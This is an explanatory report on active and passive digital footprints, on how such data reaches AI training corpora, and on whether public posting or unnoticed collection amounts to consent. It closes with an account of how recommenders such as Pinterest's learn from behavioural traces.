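# Active and passive digital footprints and consent to AI training

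## What active and passive footprints are and how they reach training data

A digital footprint is the data that a person leaves behind by using websites, phones and other digital systems. Writers on privacy commonly divide it into active and passive footprints. An active footprint is data that a person deliberately posts or shares, such as a blog post, a product review or an uploaded photo. A passive footprint is data about a person that arises or becomes accessible without that person deliberately sharing it. Much of it consists of behavioural traces, which are records that a service keeps as people use it, such as what they click, how long they watch, where they are and which keys they press. The rest comes from other people and institutions, for instance when a friend uploads a picture or a court puts its records online.

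The division between active and passive footprints matters to artificial intelligence (AI) because a chatbot or an image generator learns from a training corpus, a very large collection of text, images or records. Ordinary people produced much of that material for their own purposes, and developers seldom asked them before using it. One way to decide which uses are acceptable is to consider which kind of footprint the data came from. On this view, a person who publishes an essay has given it to the world, whereas a person whose phone logs her movements has given nothing to anyone. A developer would then need consent, meaning a free and informed agreement to a specific use, for the log but not for the essay. Testing that argument requires knowing which data is active and which is passive, and writers have never fully agreed on this.

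### From data shadow to digital footprint

The idea is older than the web. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, looked for the origin of the phrase "data shadow" in CircleID's *Where Did “Data Shadow” Come From?* (2021). Several authors had credited it to Alan Westin, whose book *Privacy and Freedom* shaped most modern discussion of privacy, but repeated searches of Westin's works did not find it. Bellovin traced the phrase to Kerstin Anér, a member of the Swedish legislature, "probably in 1972 or 1973". The earliest dated item he found is a newspaper article from July 1973, so 1972 is an estimate.

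Anér was thinking of the registers that institutions keep. *New Scientist* quoted her in 1974 as predicting that a shadow made of binary numbers would follow each person for life, recording everything the person had done, learnt, bought or failed to achieve. Others would often mistake the shadow for the person, who would suffer for its errors and never learn who was looking at it or why. In today's terms the shadow was almost wholly passive, because people had chosen to publish hardly any of the data in it.

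The term "footprint" came later. The journalist John Battelle used it for the trail of clicks that a web user leaves, which he also called "clickstream exhaust". According to the blog post *Digital Footprints Report from Pew* (2007), his usage inspired the title of *Digital Footprints*, the Pew Research Center study that made the term familiar. Mary Madden and colleagues published the study in December 2007, when social networks were new to most adults, and it dealt mainly with what people could find about themselves and each other through a search engine.

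Pew's definition of an active footprint is close to the modern one. *New Pew Internet & American Life Project Study on Online Identity Management* (Michel-Adrien, 2007) reproduces a passage in which Pew describes it as data that people contribute voluntarily, "often in specific contexts with specific audiences in mind". Pew also warns that such data easily loses its context. Someone may write a heated comment for neighbours on a community association's blog, and relatives or colleagues may read it years later without understanding the dispute. Pew thus assumed that a person could post something voluntarily without addressing it to everyone.

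In the same report, the passive footprint was personal data that becomes accessible online with no deliberate intervention by the individual. A home address in an online directory fits this definition, as does a photo that somebody else posted. A search engine's private log of its users' queries does not, because it isn't accessible to anyone outside the company.

Bradner (2008), in *Online privacy*, a column for the trade paper *Network World*, complained that Pew's discussion of footprints covered only what a Google search would bring up and left out the vast databases that Google, Yahoo and others held on each user. The complaint was a little too strong if it meant that nobody in the discussion had thought of such databases, since *Digital Footprints Report from Pew* mentions that the five most popular search engines kept search terms, the computer's address and a browser identifier for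 13 to 18 months. But it describes these records as "beyond the footprints visible to the casual searcher", which supports Bradner's reading of what "footprints" covered.

Later writers kept Pew's two terms but changed the meaning of "passive footprint". Fish (2013), in *Digital footprints*, a chapter from a book on the commercial value of personal data, credits Pew with the division but describes the passive footprint as arising when data is collected without any activation by the customer, and includes data from sensors. Most current definitions likewise refer to the collection of data rather than its accessibility. The University of Aberdeen's *What is your Digital Footprint?* lists the IP address (the number that identifies a device on a network), approximate location and browser history. EBSCO's reference article *Digital footprint* names IP tracking and cookies, the small files by which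 a website recognises a returning browser. OODA Loop, a technology news site, is unusual in keeping both senses, since its list of passive footprints includes court records and pictures posted by others as well as the collection of browsing habits.

The change of meaning matters for AI training because developers can scrape only some passive data. A scraper, a program that copies web pages automatically, can collect a public court record or a friend's public photo, but not a browsing log stored on the servers of the company that made it. Scraped corpora therefore generally contain little data from logs and cookies, but a substantial amount of what Pew defined as passive footprints. This report's definition covers both kinds, and "behavioural trace" refers to the logged kind.

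Current definitions also disagree about what makes data passive. EBSCO's test is intention, so data is passive if the user left it without meaning to. The University of Aberdeen's test is knowledge, as is that of *Digital Footprint and Its Impact on Improving Customer Experience*, a study of internet companies in Nineveh, Iraq, which describes passive data as collected without the user's express knowledge. Medical researchers use a third test, effort. *Diagnostic digital phenotyping in schizophrenia-spectrum disorders*, a review of studies that measure patients' behaviour through phones and other devices, calls a measurement passive when it requires no active involvement from the participant, as when a phone reports its position by satellite. A patient who has enrolled in such a study and installed its app knows that the phone is recording, so the data is not passive under the knowledge test,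 though it is under the other two.

The tests can classify even something as common as cookies differently. Built In's *What Is a Digital Footprint?* lists accepting cookies on a website as an active footprint, along with posting on social media, but lists the data that third-party cookies collect as a passive one. Both classifications are reasonable, because the user clicks to accept the cookies, but few users know what will be recorded afterward.

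### Volunteered, observed and inferred data

The World Economic Forum's *Personal Data* (2011) used a different scheme, sorting data by how it originates. Individuals create and explicitly share volunteered data, such as a social network profile. Others capture observed data, such as a phone's location record, by recording what individuals do, and derive inferred data, such as a credit score, by analysing the other two kinds. Martin Abrams, an American specialist in data policy, refined the scheme in *The Origins of Personal Data and Its Implications for Governance* (2014). He called volunteered data "provided", separated simple calculations from statistical inferences, and graded each type by how aware the person is likely to be of it. Within observed data, he distinguished cases where the person has some notion of being observed, such as a loyalty card or an ordinary website cookie, from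 cases where the person may have none, such as a security camera's image of a face.

Volunteered data corresponds fairly well to the active footprint, and observed data to behavioural traces. The third category, inferred data, adds to this distinction because it consists of conclusions drawn about a person, rather than things they shared or records of what they did. Those conclusions may be based entirely on active data. *Entities of Interest* (2021), a thesis on the analysis of digital traces, opens with the observation that algorithms can infer many personal and demographic traits from Facebook likes "with surprisingly high accuracy". A person may have clicked every like deliberately without ever disclosing the inferred trait.

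*Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) describes how such inferences work when the target is an individual. People rarely state sensitive attributes outright, but these attributes show in patterns across many small items: a daily routine in timestamps, a home address in locations, a political leaning in a mixture of likes and searches. Because many items usually reveal the same fact, deleting a single post or photo may not hide it, so the paper's defence looks for a set of deletions or restrictions that together break the pattern. The researchers worked with synthetic people and tuned their rules on the same synthetic groups, so their measurements do not show how exposed real users are. Their account still explains why the distinction between active and passive footprints gives weak protection against inference, because an analyst can combine likes, which are usually classed as active, with searches,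 which are usually classed as passive.

Neither scheme has an obvious place for data that one person volunteers about another. In *Life Online*, a position paper on digital inequality, Büchi, Lutz and Micheli (2017) use the phrase "be participated" for what happens to internet users, without their knowledge or against their will, when others tag, endorse, rate or comment on them. The paper cites earlier work on babies whose daily lives reach a wide public before they can know or agree. Fish counted such material as a separate social component of the footprint, with LinkedIn recommendations, eBay ratings and photo tags as examples. A recommendation is volunteered data for the person who writes it but passive data for the person it describes.

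### How the data reaches a model

Developers gather training data in two main ways, of which web scraping has drawn more attention. A scraping program starts from a list of addresses, downloads each page, saves its contents and follows its links to further pages. A website can state in a file named robots.txt which pages such programs may visit, but the file does not stop a program that ignores it. In *Towards Future-Proof, Rights-Respecting Automated Data Collection*, Kokoulina (2024) discusses scraping together with collection through application programming interfaces, which let one program request data from another. She notes that anyone can collect data in these ways and that the people concerned are often unaware of the full extent of the collection.

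Companies were collecting personal data from the web without explicit consent long before chatbots. Fish described Spock, a people-search service of the 2000s whose robot combed LinkedIn, Wikipedia and other sites and built a profile of each person it found without their explicit agreement. Anyone who wanted to leave had to remove the original source or make it private before asking Spock to delete the result, or the robot would index it again. A scraper that gathers text for a language model likewise treats whatever it can reach as available. It receives what the server sends to an anonymous visitor, such as an essay, the comments beneath it, the names of people the essay mentions and sometimes data in the page's code that no reader sees. Kuru (2024), a legal article about OpenAI's use of publicly accessible personal data to train ChatGPT, argues that only a limited part of this data appears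 to have been "manifestly made public" by the people it describes, in the European legal sense.

The other route starts with data a company already holds. A firm that runs a social network, a search engine or a chatbot has its users' data, including much that outside scrapers could not reach, such as posts with restricted audiences, viewing times, search histories and private conversations with the chatbot. It can train on these records, within the limits set by law and by what it has told its users, or sell or license them to another developer. Behavioural traces mostly reach training data this way. Companies have long used them to train the systems that recommend videos and choose advertisements, which learn to predict the next click from earlier ones. A language model can learn little about language from a raw log of clicks, but a company can use clicks to learn which of two answers its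 users preferred.

Developers then filter the data collected by either route. They strip out menus and page layout, delete duplicates, discard spam and rank the remaining pages by some measure of quality. Some also search for phone numbers, e-mail addresses and similar details and mask them. These filters work on a document's content, which gives little indication of whether its author meant it for neighbours or for the general public, or whether the person it describes had any part in posting it.

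Language models are trained in stages, and the first and largest stage is predicting text. The training program gives the model a passage, has it estimate which fragment of a word comes next, compares the estimate with the real continuation, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that continuation more probable. It repeats this across the corpus. The finished model can sometimes reproduce passages from the corpus, though it does not contain the corpus as a set of files. Later tuning uses smaller and more selective data: model answers written by people, ratings of competing answers, and in some cases real conversations with users. A public blog post is therefore most likely to enter training in the first stage, through a scraper, while a chatbot prompt is most likely to enter in a later stage, through the company that received it.

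### Four questions inside one distinction

To call a piece of data active or passive is to answer several questions at once. They can be asked separately:

1. Did the person mean to produce the data?
2. Did they know that it was recorded or accessible?
3. Whom did they mean to reach?
4. Did they know that it could train AI?

Patients in the medical studies above know about recordings that they do nothing to produce. People can also lose track of data that they shared intentionally. Pew's survey found that between a quarter and a third of American internet users in 2007 did not know whether their e-mail address, home address, home phone number or employer was available online. Some of them had presumably typed those details into a form on purpose.

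Who can see a footprint is a separate matter from both. Among adults with a visible social network profile, Pew Research Center found that 60% said anyone could see it and 38% said only friends could. Among teenagers, the figures were 40% and 59%. All of these people had created their profiles deliberately and knew that they existed, but they had chosen different audiences.

Whether people could have expected their posts to be used for AI training depends heavily on when they wrote them. Nobody who commented on a blog in 2007 could have had a present-day chatbot in mind, while someone who posts now may well have heard that companies train on public text. Even so, being generally aware of this is not the same as knowing that a particular developer will use a particular post.

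The table gives answers for seven cases. They describe what is typical, and individuals will differ.

| Case | Meant to produce the data? | Knew it was recorded or accessible? | Meant to reach | Knew it could train AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public blog post | Yes | Yes | Readers in general, often with a smaller circle in mind | No for older posts; possibly for recent ones |
| Friends-only post | Yes | Yes, to friends and the platform | Friends | Usually not, unless the platform gave clear notice |
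| Location data inside an uploaded photo | Usually not; yes if the person added it | Often not | Nobody, or the photo's viewers if the person added it | Very unlikely |
| Browsing log | No | In outline, seldom in detail | Nobody | Unlikely |
| A "like" | Yes, as a signal to others | The visible like, yes; its place in a profile, less often | The person who posted, and mutual contacts | Unlikely, beyond a sense that it shapes what they see |
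| A friend's photo of you | No; the friend did | Sometimes | Nobody; the friend chose the audience | Unlikely |
| Chatbot prompt | Yes | Usually | The chatbot, and no human reader | Sometimes, depending on notices and settings |

No row has a plain yes in every column, not even the public blog post, the standard example of an active footprint. Its author wrote it on purpose and knew that strangers could read it. Any gap is in the last two columns, between the readers the author imagined and a machine that would learn from the text years later. A post also has effects its author may never consider. Büchi and colleagues point out that it serves readers and also influences how search engines index the web. Some bloggers welcome that influence and rely on search engines to bring them visitors, so it is hard to say that they have overlooked automated copying altogether.

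The friends-only post is just as active as the blog but much less public. Alhamami (2020), in *Digital Footprints of University Students*, writes that the footprints of private profiles are accessible only to the organisation that owns the platform. Friends can also see the post, and any of them could copy it elsewhere, but a scraper cannot see it without a login. Whether such a post ends up in a corpus therefore depends chiefly on the platform's decisions. A rule that allowed training on all active data would cover this post along with the blog, even though its author took a specific step to keep it from the public.

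Sources differ on whether the location data in a photo is active or passive. *Digital Footprinting* (Girardin et al., 2008) studied tourists in Rome using aggregate records of calls and text messages on a mobile network and geotagged photos from the sharing site Flickr. It classed the network records as passive and the photo locations as active, because the users had exposed those locations. The glossary entry *digital footprint* from Western Australia's School Curriculum and Standards Authority counts photographs as active information and file metadata as passive, which would make a photo active but its coordinates passive. The better description depends on how the location was added. Someone who places a holiday photo on a map by hand means to share the location, while someone whose phone wrote the coordinates into the file may not know they are there, and a scraper may find identical files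 in both cases.

The definitions agree that a browsing log is a passive footprint. The person wanted to read a page, not make a record of reading it. The only doubt is whether they knew about the record. Many people generally understand that websites keep records, and some have clicked to accept cookies, but *An authentic self*, a paper on passive footprints, argues that the fragments add up to a hidden identity that users are mostly unaware of. It suggests that this identity may be more accurate than the one people present, because they have had no chance to edit it. If so, this accuracy makes the log valuable to anyone who wants to model human behaviour, and is also why people might object to its use.

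A single press of the like button produces two kinds of data. Büchi and colleagues describe a like as a social signal to another user that also informs the platform's advertising profiles, and they note that such small actions do not necessarily count as active participation. *Entities of Interest* lists liking among the things people willingly do online, but counts clicking on links as a passive trace. The two gestures are physically almost the same, but a like is addressed to someone. Its public signal is active by any of the tests, while its timing, the device used and its place in a series of thousands of clicks are behavioural traces.

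In the case of the friend's photo, one person shared the data and another is its subject. OODA Loop treats pictures and comments posted by others as passive footprints, which is correct for the person in the picture, although the photo is also part of the friend's active footprint. A developer who scrapes the image and its caption gets both footprints in one file and cannot apply a different rule to each. Any agreement the friend gave by posting may not have covered anyone else.

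Pew did not have to consider chatbot prompts in 2007, and they fit neither of its categories because they do not become accessible online. Under the definition used here, a prompt is active because the person typed and sent it. Users normally expect a reply but no readership, so they may include a medical history or an employer's document that they would never put in a blog post. They may also include another person's details when they paste in a message and ask for help answering it. The company receives the prompt directly, without a scraper, and can tell the user in advance whether it will train on the conversation and offer a setting to refuse. A scraper's operator cannot easily do this for the author of a web page, with whom it has never dealt.

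## Does posting something publicly amount to consent to training?

A public blog post is the kind of footprint for which consent to AI training looks easiest to establish. The argument that its author has consented has four steps:

1. The person published the post deliberately.
2. Anyone who deliberately publishes to everyone accepts whatever lawful reuse follows.
3. Training an AI model is such a reuse.
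4. Therefore the person has consented to training.

In *The Great Scrape*, a law review article on scraping and privacy, Solove and Hartzog (2025) describe the public availability of data as the most common defence of scraping. They attribute it to OpenAI and to Clearview AI, which scraped more than three billion images to build a facial recognition system. The defence can mean either that people agreed by publishing or that nobody had to ask them. The four steps support only the first claim, and only if all three premises hold.

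### Who published, and to whom

The first premise is true of the blogger, but researchers and companies can easily apply it to people for whom it is false. In March 2006, sociologists from Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles, downloaded the Facebook profiles of an entire first-year college class. They had permission from Facebook and the college, but had not asked the students. In September 2008, they released the first part of the data, without names, as "Tastes, Ties, and Time". Within days, Zimmer identified the unnamed college as Harvard using only the dataset's public codebook and the researchers' remarks, as he recounts in *But the data is already public* (2010). The team suspended access to the data in October.

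Jason Kaufman, who led the project, replied that the team had collected only what was already available on Facebook. Zimmer objected that this depended on who was looking. Facebook let members show a profile to everyone or only to their own network, and the research assistants who downloaded the profiles belonged to the Harvard network. A student who had hidden her profile from everyone outside Harvard could therefore end up in a dataset meant for general release. The assistants could open the profiles of 1,446 of the 1,640 students. Zimmer does not say how many of those students had restricted their profiles to Harvard, so his account doesn't show how often the method bypassed that setting.

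A scraper that works without a login is less likely to make this mistake than a platform that trains on its own records, but the first premise still fails for anyone whose picture a friend posted. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), a study of a scraped collection of 12.8 billion captioned images called CommonPool, also distinguishes the people who upload images from the people shown in them.

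### What silence can agree to

Even when the author did publish to everyone, the second premise treats publishing as a sign of agreement to later uses that the author never mentioned. Philosophers call agreement without words or action tacit consent, and have discussed it mostly in relation to the state. John Locke held that people consent to a country's government by living there. In 1976 A. John Simmons argued that few citizens, if any, have done so. His reasons also apply to publishing, because it too is an ordinary activity that people take up for their own purposes and that is supposed to count as agreement to something else.

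Simmons defined consent as giving another person a special right to act in an area where normally only the consenter is free to act. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a summary of his paper, includes his example of a board meeting. The chairman announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of on Thursday and that attendance is compulsory, and asks for objections. The members stay silent, and in doing so they consent. Simmons thought that silence could have this effect only under five conditions:

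1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows this.
2. The person has a definite and reasonable period in which to object, and knows how to do it.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. The means of objecting are reasonable and reasonably easy to use.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

Suppose that in 2012 a woman asked on a gardening forum why her tomatoes had split. She knew that strangers could read the thread and that a search engine might list it. She could not have known that her consent to training a chatbot was at issue, because no developer was asking for it. The next three conditions also fail, because nobody invited objections, set a deadline for them, or told her where to send them.

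Being able to delete the post in the years since then gives her little protection, because she would have to know that there was a reason to delete it, and deletion would not remove copies that others had already made. Her forum's robots.txt file offers little more, since the site's owner controls it. According to Hong and colleagues, site owners began changing these files in 2023 to restrict scraping for AI, whereas CommonPool's makers used snapshots of the web from 2014 to 2022. Lyons (2020) argues in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* that informed consent has to come beforehand, so a later offer of removal cannot supply it. He makes this point about an exhibition of face photographs from research datasets, whose organisers offered to remove any picture on request.

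The same gardener posting in 2026 may well know that companies train models on public text, but if the forum has told her nothing about it, this knowledge does little to establish consent. A person who talks on a train knows that other passengers might record her, but she has not agreed to a recording. The gardener also has no clear occasion to object. Solove and Hartzog note that Google's privacy policy allows the company to train its models on publicly available information, but she has no reason to read that policy before posting on a gardening forum. *Context, Consent, and Control* (Salvaggio, 2024) describes registers where people can ask developers to leave their work out. No single register binds every company, so someone who wanted to object would have to track down each model separately, which is hard to reconcile with the fourth condition.

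The fifth condition is easier to meet. Solove and Hartzog write that scraping puts people in an impossible position, because they must assume that anyone can exploit what they share publicly with some. But Simmons required only that the consequences of objecting not be extremely harmful. The surest way to object is to stop posting in public. Someone with a question about tomatoes would lose little by doing so, but the loss would be serious for a freelance journalist, or for a patient with a disease so rare that she can find others who have it only online.

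Now suppose the forum does tell the gardener, in a notice above the posting box, that it will license new posts to two named developers from the first of next month. A switch beside the notice lets members keep their posts out. She reads the notice, has a fortnight to think about it and leaves the switch alone. She has then consented as surely as the silent board members did. Her consent covers only the two named developers, not a third company whose scraper copies the thread.

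Many members would not read the notice. Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, alters Simmons's example so that one board member daydreams through the chairman's announcement. Simmons thought it absurd that anyone could consent unintentionally, but Edward argues that the daydreamer may have done so, because he was responsible for not paying attention. On that view, a clear notice could bind a member who ignored it. It is much harder to hold users responsible for missing a change made quietly. In 2023 the video-call company Zoom quietly altered its privacy notice to cover AI training, then retreated after critics drew attention to the change. Edward also accepts that people can consent to small print they have not read by signing a contract. But Solove and Hartzog regard most privacy consent as a fiction, since people click "accept" without understanding what will follow.

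Some acts convey consent by convention, without any notice. Archard (2009), in *A Nod's as Good as a Wink*, asks what a woman consents to when she orders from a waiter. Presumably she agrees to pay the bill, because everyone who eats in restaurants knows the rule. Publishing has conventions too, and a blogger who leaves her pages open can hardly complain when a search engine lists them or another writer quotes a line. But a convention can show consent only if it exists when the person acts, and no convention covered training chatbots in 2012. There is probably none even now, since many site owners are trying to keep AI crawlers out.

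Many authors would have agreed to training if a developer had asked, but that does not mean they consented. Simmons distinguished acts of agreeing from acts which show that a person would agree. A blogger who often wrote enthusiastically about machine learning in 2012 gave only good evidence that she would have agreed. Letting others copy her work under an open licence was not consent to training either. Lyons points out that, for pictures of private individuals, such a licence deals only with copyright and does not replace informed consent.

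The phrase "whatever lawful reuse" also makes the second premise circular where the law requires consent for training. Training is lawful there only if people have consented, so the premise cannot prove that they did. European regulators do not accept posting as consent to scraping. The word "whatever" is also too broad. Hugging Face's *I Clicked "I Agree", But What Am I Really Consenting To?* (2025) describes a hypothetical voice actor who agrees to record an audiobook and later hears a political endorsement generated by a model trained on the recording. The actor's agreement to record the audiobook did not cover that use.

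### Whether training fits the setting

A more careful second premise would be that authors accept the kinds of reuse that fit the place where they published. The third premise would then have to be that training fits. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a way to judge whether it does. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its social setting, such as medicine, education or friendship.

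A complete statement of such a norm includes five parameters: the subject whom the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle. The first three are people or organisations in their social roles. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes. The subject's consent is one of many such conditions. Information may also pass in confidence, for payment, because the law requires it, or in exchange for similar information.

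The parameters help identify what has changed even when the information has not. People in a park can usually see who is looking at them. If someone installs a camera, the same people remain just as visible but cannot see who is watching, so the principle of reciprocity no longer holds. The table applies the parameters to a restaurant review and to a post in an illness support group that strangers can read without logging in.

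| Parameter | Review as posted | Review in training | Support-group post as posted | Support-group post in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The reviewer and the restaurant's staff | The same | The patient, often relatives too | The same |
| Sender | The reviewer | The review site or a scraper's operator | The patient | The platform or a scraper's operator |
| Recipient | People choosing where to eat; the owner | A developer, and indirectly the model's users | Other patients and carers | A developer, and indirectly the model's users |
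| Information type | Opinions of food, service and price | The same | Symptoms, medicines, fears | The same |
| Transmission principle | Offered freely to help others choose | Automatic copying without notice | Shared in trust, in exchange for others' experiences | Automatic copying without notice |

Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of established norms, and training departs from them in both cases. She accepts some departures, because many new flows of information do good. To judge a departure, the analyst first weighs the interests of the people affected, then ethical and political values such as fairness and freedom of speech, and finally the purposes of the setting.

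Training on the review seems acceptable by this standard. The reviewer risks little, and a model that has learnt from thousands of reviews may help people choose a restaurant, which is what she was trying to do. The judgment would be different if she had accused a named waiter of stealing, because the accusation could harm his job and he had no part in the exchange.

Training on the support-group post is harder to justify, even though the post is just as deliberate and just as public. Its author wrote frankly because others in the group had done so, and she expected to hear from people in the same position. A developer who collects the post discloses nothing in return. The harm may also extend beyond her. Nissenbaum observes that patients who fear where their information will go may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which endangers other people's health as well as their own. Similarly,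 members of a support group who learnt that companies were collecting their posts might say less or leave, and the group would then be of little use to anyone.

Medical purposes can also count in favour of a new flow of information. Nissenbaum accepts that public health may justify passing on information against a patient's wishes, so someone might defend training a model that helps doctors recognise a rare disease. That defence would have to rest on the model's purpose and the protection it gave patients, and the page being public would add little support.

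The five parameters of contextual integrity cover who receives information but not what the recipient does with it, and Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded that the theory needs a parameter for use. Salvaggio, for example, distinguishes between researchers searching the web archive Common Crawl for hate speech and AI companies using it to find images for training. Nissenbaum also concedes that established norms may be the ones that suit the powerful. If people keep posting for another ten years knowing that developers train on public text, her presumption in favour of established norms may come to favour training, even though nobody asked them.

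### Obscurity and scale

People commonly expect that most of them will go unnoticed in public settings. Hartzog and Stutzman (2013), in *The Case for Online Obscurity*, argue that internet users rely on this perhaps more than on anything else to protect their privacy. They call information obscure if it lacks at least one of four things that help people find or understand it: visibility to search engines, unrestricted access, a link to an identifiable person, and clarity. A blog open only to invited readers and hidden from search engines lacks two of these and is almost completely obscure. A Twitter account with a first name and a blurred photo is easier to find but still somewhat obscure, because only some readers can tell whose it is or follow its private references.

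Obscurity therefore comes in degrees, which a division between public and private data cannot capture. Stanford CIS (2013) notes that the effort of finding obscure information deters less committed people, although determined searchers with the right tools can always get through. Scraping removes much of that effort. A program that follows links will reach page forty of a forum thread, which few people would open, and can do so across millions of threads.

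Critics reply that people who rely on obscurity are confusing privacy with the hope that nobody will look. Jane Kirtley, whom Hartzog and Stutzman quote, made this argument about court records, saying that moving a public document from paper to a computer does not make it any less public. The US Supreme Court took the opposite view in a case about the FBI's compilations of criminal records. It found a "vast difference" between records scattered among courthouses and police stations and a computerised summary of them in one place.

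Kaufman, one of the Facebook researchers, gave a reply similar to Kirtley's. He asked whether someone who took notes in a public square would need consent from the people he watched. Zimmer called the comparison false. An observer in a square sees whoever happens to be there, cannot watch them all at once, and has to guess their age or ethnicity. The Facebook team, by contrast, started with a list of an entire class, planned to return to it every year for four years, and recorded political views, sexual interests and friendships.

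The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, defends scraping on similar grounds, as automated browsing that records what a human visitor could record by hand. Solove and Hartzog answer that scraping takes so much less effort that it is a different kind of activity, since nobody could have assembled Clearview's database by hand. Clearview is a strong example because its system exists to identify individuals, but it is less relevant to a corpus whose developer wants examples of English prose.

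Obscurity is a stronger reason to object to collecting and releasing data than to training on it. A post that was one of billions of training documents is usually harder to find in the finished language model than it was on the forum, but a searchable corpus makes it easier to find. The makers of LAION-5B, an image collection that overlaps with CommonPool, pointed to a search tool that people could use to look for their own pictures and ask for their removal. Hong and colleagues observe that anyone else could use the same tool to gather information about them.

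### Arguments that nobody had to ask

A developer can accept all these objections and still claim to have done nothing wrong. On Simmons's definition, consent matters only when an action falls within an area that is normally the consenter's alone. If learning from public text falls outside any such area, the text's author had no permission to give or withhold. There are three serious arguments for this view, and none assumes that the author agreed.

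One argument against requiring consent compares the model to a human reader. People learn to write by reading strangers' work, absorbing facts, turns of phrase and ways of arguing. They never ask the writers' permission, and they may earn a living from what they have learnt. A trained model likewise retains mostly general patterns. On this view, anyone who thinks that a machine's learning requires consent but a reader's does not has to identify a difference that justifies the distinction.

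Salvaggio offers two replies to the comparison between AI training and human reading. The first is that a model does not exist until someone trains it, so there is no learner beforehand who could hold a "right to learn". The second is that such a right would not include a right to profit at other people's expense. The second reply is weak by itself, because human readers also profit from what they learn. The first is stronger because it shifts attention to the company. Unlike the ordinary readers the author was addressing, the company copies the text in bulk to make a product, and a person who welcomes readers need not welcome that. The comparison is therefore incomplete, but this does not yet show that the company needs consent.

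Models can also memorise parts of their training data closely enough to reproduce them, which further weakens the comparison with a human reader. Hong and colleagues cite research in which attackers extracted training data from ChatGPT, including personal details. They also cite research in which image generators, given captions from their training data, produced pictures almost identical to the originals. A person who memorised a stranger's address and recited it to anyone who asked could not excuse this as only reading.

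Another argument is that training is impersonal. Nobody at the company reads the gardener's post, forms an opinion of her or makes a decision about her, and the model would be practically the same without it. Solove and Hartzog classify scraping as surveillance, using the sociologist David Lyon's definition, which requires focused attention to personal details for purposes such as influence or management. That definition fits Clearview's use of faces well, but it fits poorly for a developer who wants a model to learn how English sentences work and would be content with a corpus that contained no personal details.

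Zimmer would object that a person can be wronged without suffering harm. He contrasts the view that privacy is about preventing harm with the view that it protects dignity. On the dignity view, taking people's information out of its intended sphere and amassing it in a database is already an affront. People who accept this view will take little comfort in the impersonality of training, and may even find it part of the insult. On the harm view, impersonality is a good defence as long as the model retains nothing about the individual. That condition matters for corpora such as CommonPool, in which Hong and colleagues found credit card and passport numbers and estimate that at least 136,000 images show people's résumés. They add that such details may not be extractable from a model trained on the corpus, so the strength of the defence depends on the system and on how well its developer has tested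 it.

The remaining argument is that public speech is a shared resource. Everyone who speaks in public uses words, facts, jokes and recipes that came from others, and adds to them. People can't take back an idea once others have heard it, and public life would be poorer if they could. Search engines, historians and journalists all depend on being free to use what others have said publicly. Solove and Hartzog criticize scraping but oppose a complete ban. They think it would obstruct research and journalism, and would protect large platforms that already hold enough data of their own. They also oppose making scraping depend on users' consent, because websites would get users to click "agree" and then sell the data in deals that left the users out.

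This is probably the best of the three arguments for material like the gardener's question and its answers, which are useful to anyone who grows tomatoes. It justifies less when a post contains a patient's list of medicines, because the list is a fact about one person and others can discuss the disease without it. The argument also doesn't justify memorising such a post and reproducing it. A common stock of ideas and expressions gives everyone a reason to learn from what others say, but not to repeat a particular person's account of her illness with her name attached.

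The difference between consent and these arguments matters in practice when someone refuses. Suppose the gardener ends her next post by forbidding anyone to train on it. A developer who had relied on her consent no longer has it for that post, while one who maintains that no consent was needed may carry on but has to justify this to someone who has refused. The justification will depend on what the post contains, what the model is for and whether the model could repeat her words. It gains little from the fact that she wrote the post on purpose, and much the same justification could cover a public court record that its subject never posted.

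## Does collection without awareness rule out training?

The gardener who asked a forum about her tomatoes probably gave little thought to the forum's record of which threads she opened, how long she stayed on each and where she stopped scrolling. Companies also train AI on behavioural traces like these, and they cannot defend the practice by saying that she published them. Whether her lack of awareness rules out training depends partly on what a model learns from the record.

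### From past clicks to the next one

Recommenders, the systems that choose what to show a user next, learn mainly from behavioural traces. In *PinFM*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe one they built at Pinterest, a site where people save pictures to personal collections. The training data lists up to 16,000 of each user's past actions in chronological order. Each entry records the time, the type of action (a save, a click, a hide), the part of the site where it happened and the picture's ID number. The training program cuts these histories into segments of a few hundred actions, and the model learns to predict what each user did next.

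Suppose one segment shows that a user saved a picture of a raised flower bed, clicked on a compost bin and hid a pair of running shoes. The model turns these entries into a list of numbers that summarises her interests at that moment. The record shows that she then saved a picture of a greenhouse. The program scores how well the summary matches the greenhouse, scores it against pictures from other users' histories, and calculates a penalty, or loss:

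loss = −log [ e^(s/τ) ÷ ( e^(s/τ) + Σ e^(sₖ/τ) ) ]

Here s is the greenhouse's score, the sₖ are the other pictures' scores, and τ controls how much differences in score matter. The fraction in the square brackets is the greenhouse's share of the total. The loss is about 0.22 when that share is 80% and about 2.3 when it is 10%. The program then adjusts the model slightly to reduce the loss, much as it would for a language model predicting the next fragment of a word. Because people often follow several interests at once, Chen and colleagues also trained the model to predict other pictures that the user engaged with soon afterwards.

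Pinterest later tuned the model on three weeks of data from particular parts of the site. In this stage, the model receives a user's history with a candidate picture added at the end, and helps to estimate how likely the user is to save, click or hide that picture. In a test on live users, saves on the home feed rose by 2.6% compared with Pinterest's existing recommender.

Such models need a great deal of data. Pinterest trained one with over 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on two years of user activity, and the model now serves more than half a billion people. Meta (2025) reports that its advertising model must learn from billions of daily interactions between users and adverts, few of which are clicks or purchases. Netflix trains on hundreds of billions of interactions from over 300 million users, according to *Foundation Model for Personalized Recommendation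 at Scale*, ZenML's summary of Netflix's work. Brüel Gabrielsson (2026) writes in *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* that companies increasingly train similar models on payments and workforce activity. The paper's own experiments used about a billion searches, views, clicks and purchases by shoppers. Most recommenders still predict one item at a time, but *From Tokens to Behaviors* (2026) describes one that forecasts an ordered series of a user's future actions.

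### Accepted suggestions and recorded keystrokes

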